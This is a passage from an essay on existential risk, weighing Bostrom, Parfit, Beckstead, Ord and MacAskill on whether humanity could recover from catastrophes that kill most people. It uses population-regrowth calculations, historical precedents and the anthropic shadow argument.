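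Bostrom can reply to the first charge that he was comparing the disasters with the whole of human history, not denying what the victims lost. He begins the sentence about ripples by calling the events tragic for those affected. He also wrote that an endurable risk could still be very serious or unacceptable, and that a world war or a Nazi-style empire could be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups even if humanity recovered. The word "mere" was a poor choice, but he used it to make a claim about scale.

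The reply doesn't address Torres's worry about priorities, which comes from multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives. People can reject that method, or believe it is wrong to sacrifice others for such a gamble, and still agree with Bostrom about the graph.

The evidence differs for the two parts of his claim about scale. The first part, about total happiness and suffering, is roughly right if years of life are a fair measure. People lived about 300 billion person-years in the twentieth century. If each of the Second World War's 70 million dead lost 40 years, the war removed 2.8 billion person-years, or just under 1% of the total. This leaves out lost births, injuries and grief, but even a loss several times larger would be a small share of the century's total.

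The second part, that past disasters did not determine the fate of the species, is much harder to know and doesn't follow from a population graph. In the same paper, Bostrom describes the first atomic explosion, in July 1945, as the first human-made existential risk. The United States built that bomb because of the Second World War. Without the war, somebody would probably still have built one, but perhaps later and in a less hostile world. The war may therefore have greatly changed humanity's prospects, even though it barely shows on a population graph.

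Derek Parfit had made the underlying comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

The first step, killing 99% of today's roughly 8.3 billion people, would cause about 8.2 billion deaths, and the second, killing the survivors, would cause only 83 million more. But the second step would also prevent all the survivors' descendants from existing. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years with only a billion people alive at a time, the future person-years lost would be about 3,000 times those lost by the 8.2 billion dead, assuming each of them lost 40 years. A person-affecting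 view like Narveson's leaves out those future lives, so on that view the first step is much worse. Parfit also gave a reason for considering the second step worse that doesn't depend on adding up happy lives. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction would prevent most of what people might yet achieve in science, art and justice.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about most people in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a catastrophe that kills 80% instead of 99%. Only about a quarter of the members of the public surveyed saw a greater difference between that catastrophe and extinction than between no catastrophe and that catastrophe. The share rose to about three-quarters when the question stipulated a very good long-term future if humanity survived. Part of the disagreement with Parfit was evidently about what would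 happen to the survivors' descendants.

Parfit's ranking depends heavily on whether the survivors would recover. Suppose the long-term future matters far more than anything else. If the survivors of a 99% loss would be certain to rebuild, nearly all the loss comes from the last 1% of deaths. If they would have a 90% chance of rebuilding, the first 99% of deaths remove a tenth of the future's expected value, and the last 1% remove the rest. If the chance is 50%, the two groups of deaths are about equally bad. The better the future would have been, the more even a small chance of failing to recover matters.

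### How a recovered population could be on a worse path

In 2015 the philosopher Nick Beckstead, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, set out two positions in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*. Both assume that the very long-term future matters most. The first is that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction with its prospects largely unchanged, so almost all effort should go into preventing extinction. The second, which Beckstead defends, is that disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people threaten the long-term future about as much as extinction events do.

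The second position can hold even if recovery is likely, and Beckstead himself thinks recovery is much more likely than not. He argues that for almost every risk, with advanced AI as a possible exception, a disaster that leaves survivors is far more probable than one that kills everyone. With invented figures of 10% for the chance of a disaster with survivors this century and 0.1% for the chance of extinction, the two would be equally dangerous to the long-term future if one in a hundred disasters with survivors led to permanent failure.

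Beckstead doubts that the chance of failure is negligible because nobody knows what causes progress. Scientific knowledge, incomes and political freedom have all grown at an unprecedented rate in the past few centuries, and historians disagree about why. He compares humanity to the owner of a young redwood who has little experience with saplings. The owner may be confident that cutting off 40% of the branches won't kill the tree at once, but can't know how it will grow afterwards.

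He suggests several ways in which the survivors' descendants could regain their numbers and still be worse off in the long run. Science may depend on having enough people with tacit knowledge of how to do original research, students to learn it from them, and institutions to fund the work. If a disaster fell mostly on the few regions where these are concentrated, progress could stall for decades or end. Humanity would then be exposed to other dangers for longer. If the risk of extinction were one in 10,000 a year, for example, a stall of 500 years would carry a total risk of about 5%. People might also use up fossil fuels before finding replacements.

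Politics could also change for the worse. A disaster that weakened open societies more than authoritarian ones could leave a dictatorship as the leading power, and later technology might make its rule permanent. A world of eight billion people under such a regime would count as recovered by demographic measures. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers this case, since humanity would have permanently lost much of its potential. The disagreement is therefore more about how often lesser disasters lead to such an outcome than about the concept itself.

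A disaster could also improve the long-term path by serving as a warning or by delaying dangerous technologies until people were wiser. Beckstead doubts both, because warnings tend to be specific. The 1918 influenza encouraged later work on pandemics but did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Colin Rust, a reader of the GiveWell post, pointed out that the Black Death is usually thought to have helped peasants in western Europe. Beckstead answered that rapid progress had not yet begun, so the plague couldn't have interrupted it. That is fair, but it also means that his own case rests on the absence of evidence. The GiveWell post gives reasons not to assume that progress would resume, but little basis for estimating the chance that it wouldn't.

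### Why survivors would probably rebuild

Recovery first requires that some people survive the years just after the disaster. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's people, and thought extinction unlikely in all three. Even the deadliest would leave about 800,000 survivors. Stores of food and other goods would last so few people long enough for them to learn to farm or fish. The survivors would also live in many separate groups, so most of the groups could fail without humanity dying out.

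That argument works best when the deaths leave supplies intact, as in a pandemic. It is weaker when people die of hunger, because they would eat the stored food before the population fell. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could put enough soot into the atmosphere to starve more than five billion people within about two years. They assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would adapt only in limited ways, so better preparation could lower the toll. Billions would still survive in their model, but the stored food would be gone.

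The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that even a collapsed civilisation could probably re-establish itself. He writes that isolated peoples have founded civilisations independently at least seven times. Survivors would start with advantages those founders lacked, including domesticated crops and animals, books, tools, and the knowledge that an advanced society is possible. Ruined cities would be full of refined metal, and reworking an iron railing is much easier than smelting ore.

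William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He uses Hiroshima to illustrate how resilient people can be, and thinks humanity would probably recover even from losing 99% of its population. Hiroshima is a poor precedent for a global loss, since perhaps half of its residents in 1950 had been away when the bomb fell or had moved in from elsewhere. His better argument is that farming would be hard to lose because hundreds of millions of people know how to grow food. By the redundancy calculation, a skill that common would survive almost any random loss of people.

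Ord and MacAskill disagree about how easily survivors could get coal, which powered the first industrial revolution. Ord expects that they could reach it more easily than eighteenth-century miners did, through abandoned mines and stockpiles. MacAskill worries that people are burning the deposits nearest the surface, which would make a second industrialisation harder, and he gives this as one reason to leave coal in the ground. Charcoal, hydropower and salvaged equipment could replace some of the coal, but no society has industrialised without fossil fuels, so it is unknown whether they could replace enough.

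Independent origins also provide better evidence for farming and cities than for industry, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Beckstead asked historians whether it had been bound to happen, and they disagreed. David Christian thought that a species able to pass on large amounts of knowledge would almost inevitably learn to use fossil fuels at some point. He noted that four parts of the world with little contact had developed along similar lines, though at different speeds. Joel Mokyr believed that industry needed an unusual scientific culture, which arose in Europe and might never have arisen anywhere else. Other countries copied Britain once it had industrialised, so we can't know whether China or India would have industrialised on their own. Survivors of a catastrophe would also have machines and textbooks to copy, which would make their task easier even if Mokyr is right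 about the first industrialisation.

More recent work tries to estimate how much food survivors could produce. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf, Florian Jehn and colleagues modelled yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat after a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. In the model, yields fell by 15 to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers still had some fuel, fertiliser and pesticides to ration. Once these ran out, yields were 35 to 48% below normal. Parts of Europe and the Americas lost up to 75%, while most African countries, whose farmers use fewer of these supplies, lost less.

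If yields halved on the same land after half the population had died, there would be as much food per person as before. If they halved after a disaster that killed 10%, there would be just over half as much, and famine would kill many more. In the first few years, the loss of industry is therefore most dangerous when most people survive the disaster. The model covers only yields per hectare, though, and survivors without tractors could not farm as many hectares each.

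Jehn has also looked at how long past societies took to recover from collapse, which few researchers have studied. Recovery time depends on what has to recover. The Greeks stopped writing after their palace kingdoms fell around 1200 BCE and began again, with a new alphabet, about four centuries later. The city of Rome had perhaps a million people under the early emperors and did not reach a million again until the 1930s, although Italy had passed its Roman population long before. These cases suggest that complex institutions can take centuries to return even when the surrounding population survives.

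### Regrowth after a 99% loss

If 99% of the world's people died, about 83 million would be left, roughly as many as lived on Earth in the first millennium BCE. The formula gives a recovery time of 4.605 (the natural logarithm of 100) divided by the growth rate.

| Yearly growth | Comparison | Years to regain the old number |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | American colonies, doubling every 25 years | about 165 |
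| 1% | World growth in the 1930s | 460 |
| 0.1% | Two and a half times the average before 1700 | 4,600 |
| 0.04% | World average from 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 11,500 |

Estimates of recovery time vary by a factor of seventy depending on the growth rate chosen. The world took about 2,500 years to grow from 100 million people to its present size, an average of less than 0.2% a year, and most of that growth came after 1900. Survivors with plenty of good land and some knowledge of hygiene, vaccination and modern crops could probably increase their numbers much faster than ancient farmers did. The population of colonial America grew by 2.8% a year without antibiotics, though immigration contributed a little and the colonists traded with industrialising Britain.

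The surviving population also might not start growing at once. If hunger and disease first halved it again, recovery would take an extra 69 years at 1% annual growth, or 690 at 0.1%. Even a recovery that took 4,600 years would be short compared with the million years that a typical mammal species lasts, which is the comparison Bostrom and Parfit have in mind. However, there would be ample opportunity for another disaster on the same timescale.

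### How far the precedents reach

Most of the disasters from which countries recovered killed far less than half the population, so the recovery that Kugler and colleagues found among belligerents after 1920 is weak evidence about losses of 50% or more. A society may have thresholds that small losses don't reach. For example, a market of 100 traders that needs 60 to function would survive the loss of 10 but not of 50. The best evidence that societies can withstand larger losses is the Black Death. England lost nearly half its people in three years, and its courts, church and markets went on working. But most English villagers grew their own food. Cities that depend on electricity and deliveries from other continents might have thresholds that a fourteenth-century village lacked.

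Outsiders also helped in many of the quickest recoveries. American aid reached Germany and Japan, Vietnamese instructors taught in Cambodia's medical school, and migrants from Baffin Island brought the kayak back to the Inughuit. Hirshleifer's Econlib article describes this outside help as one of the most reliable patterns after disasters. A catastrophe that struck everywhere would leave no outsiders to help.

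Few catastrophes would strike everywhere equally, however. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, looked for island countries that could still feed themselves, and found Australia and New Zealand among the most promising. Together they have over 30 million people, far more than the few million that the Office of Technology Assessment thought could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable conditions. Conditions might not be favourable, because both countries import much of their fuel, medicine and machinery. Still, a surviving country could help others regain lost skills, as the Baffin Island migrants did for the Inughuit. A pandemic that reached every country would be worse in this respect than a war in the northern hemisphere.

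High fertility drove most past recoveries, and much of the world no longer has it. It might return if a catastrophe removed the conditions that keep families small, such as long schooling, paid work for women, pensions and reliable contraception. Groups that have large families today, like the Amish, would also make up a growing share of the survivors' descendants. If the conditions that keep families small persisted, births could stay low, but the survivors would still have much of their economy and institutions. The dangers of low fertility and of economic and institutional collapse therefore partly offset each other. More births wouldn't guarantee growth, though, because many more children would die without modern medicine.

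The formula allows for only one disaster, but real disasters recur and often cause each other. Colin Rust observed in another comment on the GiveWell post that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. If a further disaster killed 10% of people every century after the 99% loss, average yearly growth would fall by about 0.105 percentage points. A population that would otherwise grow by 1% a year would then need 515 years to recover instead of 460, and one that would otherwise grow by 0.1% would never recover. England's population eventually recovered despite repeated plagues, which is some reason for optimism, but it took almost three centuries.

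The historical record is also biased, because only survivors can study it. If 1,000 planets like Earth each suffered five great catastrophes, with a 20% chance of extinction each time, about 328 would still be inhabited at the end. Everyone on those planets would find that their ancestors had recovered from every catastrophe, just as they would if the chance of extinction had been zero. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper, and warned that it could lead people to underestimate the risk of extinction.

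In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas argues against the claim that the shadow distorts the evidence. In the example, a planet is three times as likely to have living inhabitants if the catastrophes were harmless, so their existence may itself be evidence that the risk was low. Philosophers disagree about whether people may reason from their own existence in this way.

Humanity's long survival also suggests that the risk of extinction from natural disasters is low. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) pointed out that if the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been one in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. They found that survivorship bias was unlikely to overturn this result. This limit doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which have existed for less than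 a century.

The anthropic problem does not affect evidence from particular countries and peoples, because outsiders can observe the populations that did not recover. Archaeologists know that the Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century. Ordinary survivorship bias still makes recoveries easier to find, because peoples who disappeared left fewer records and studies of modern states omit groups that never had a state.

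Human ancestors may have survived a far worse collapse. Wangjie Hu and colleagues (2023) inferred from the DNA of living people that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding adults around 930,000 years ago. Other geneticists suspect that the method produced the apparent crash. If the crash did happen, it shows that a very small population can avoid extinction, but not that it will recover soon, since by the same estimate numbers stayed that low for about 117,000 years.
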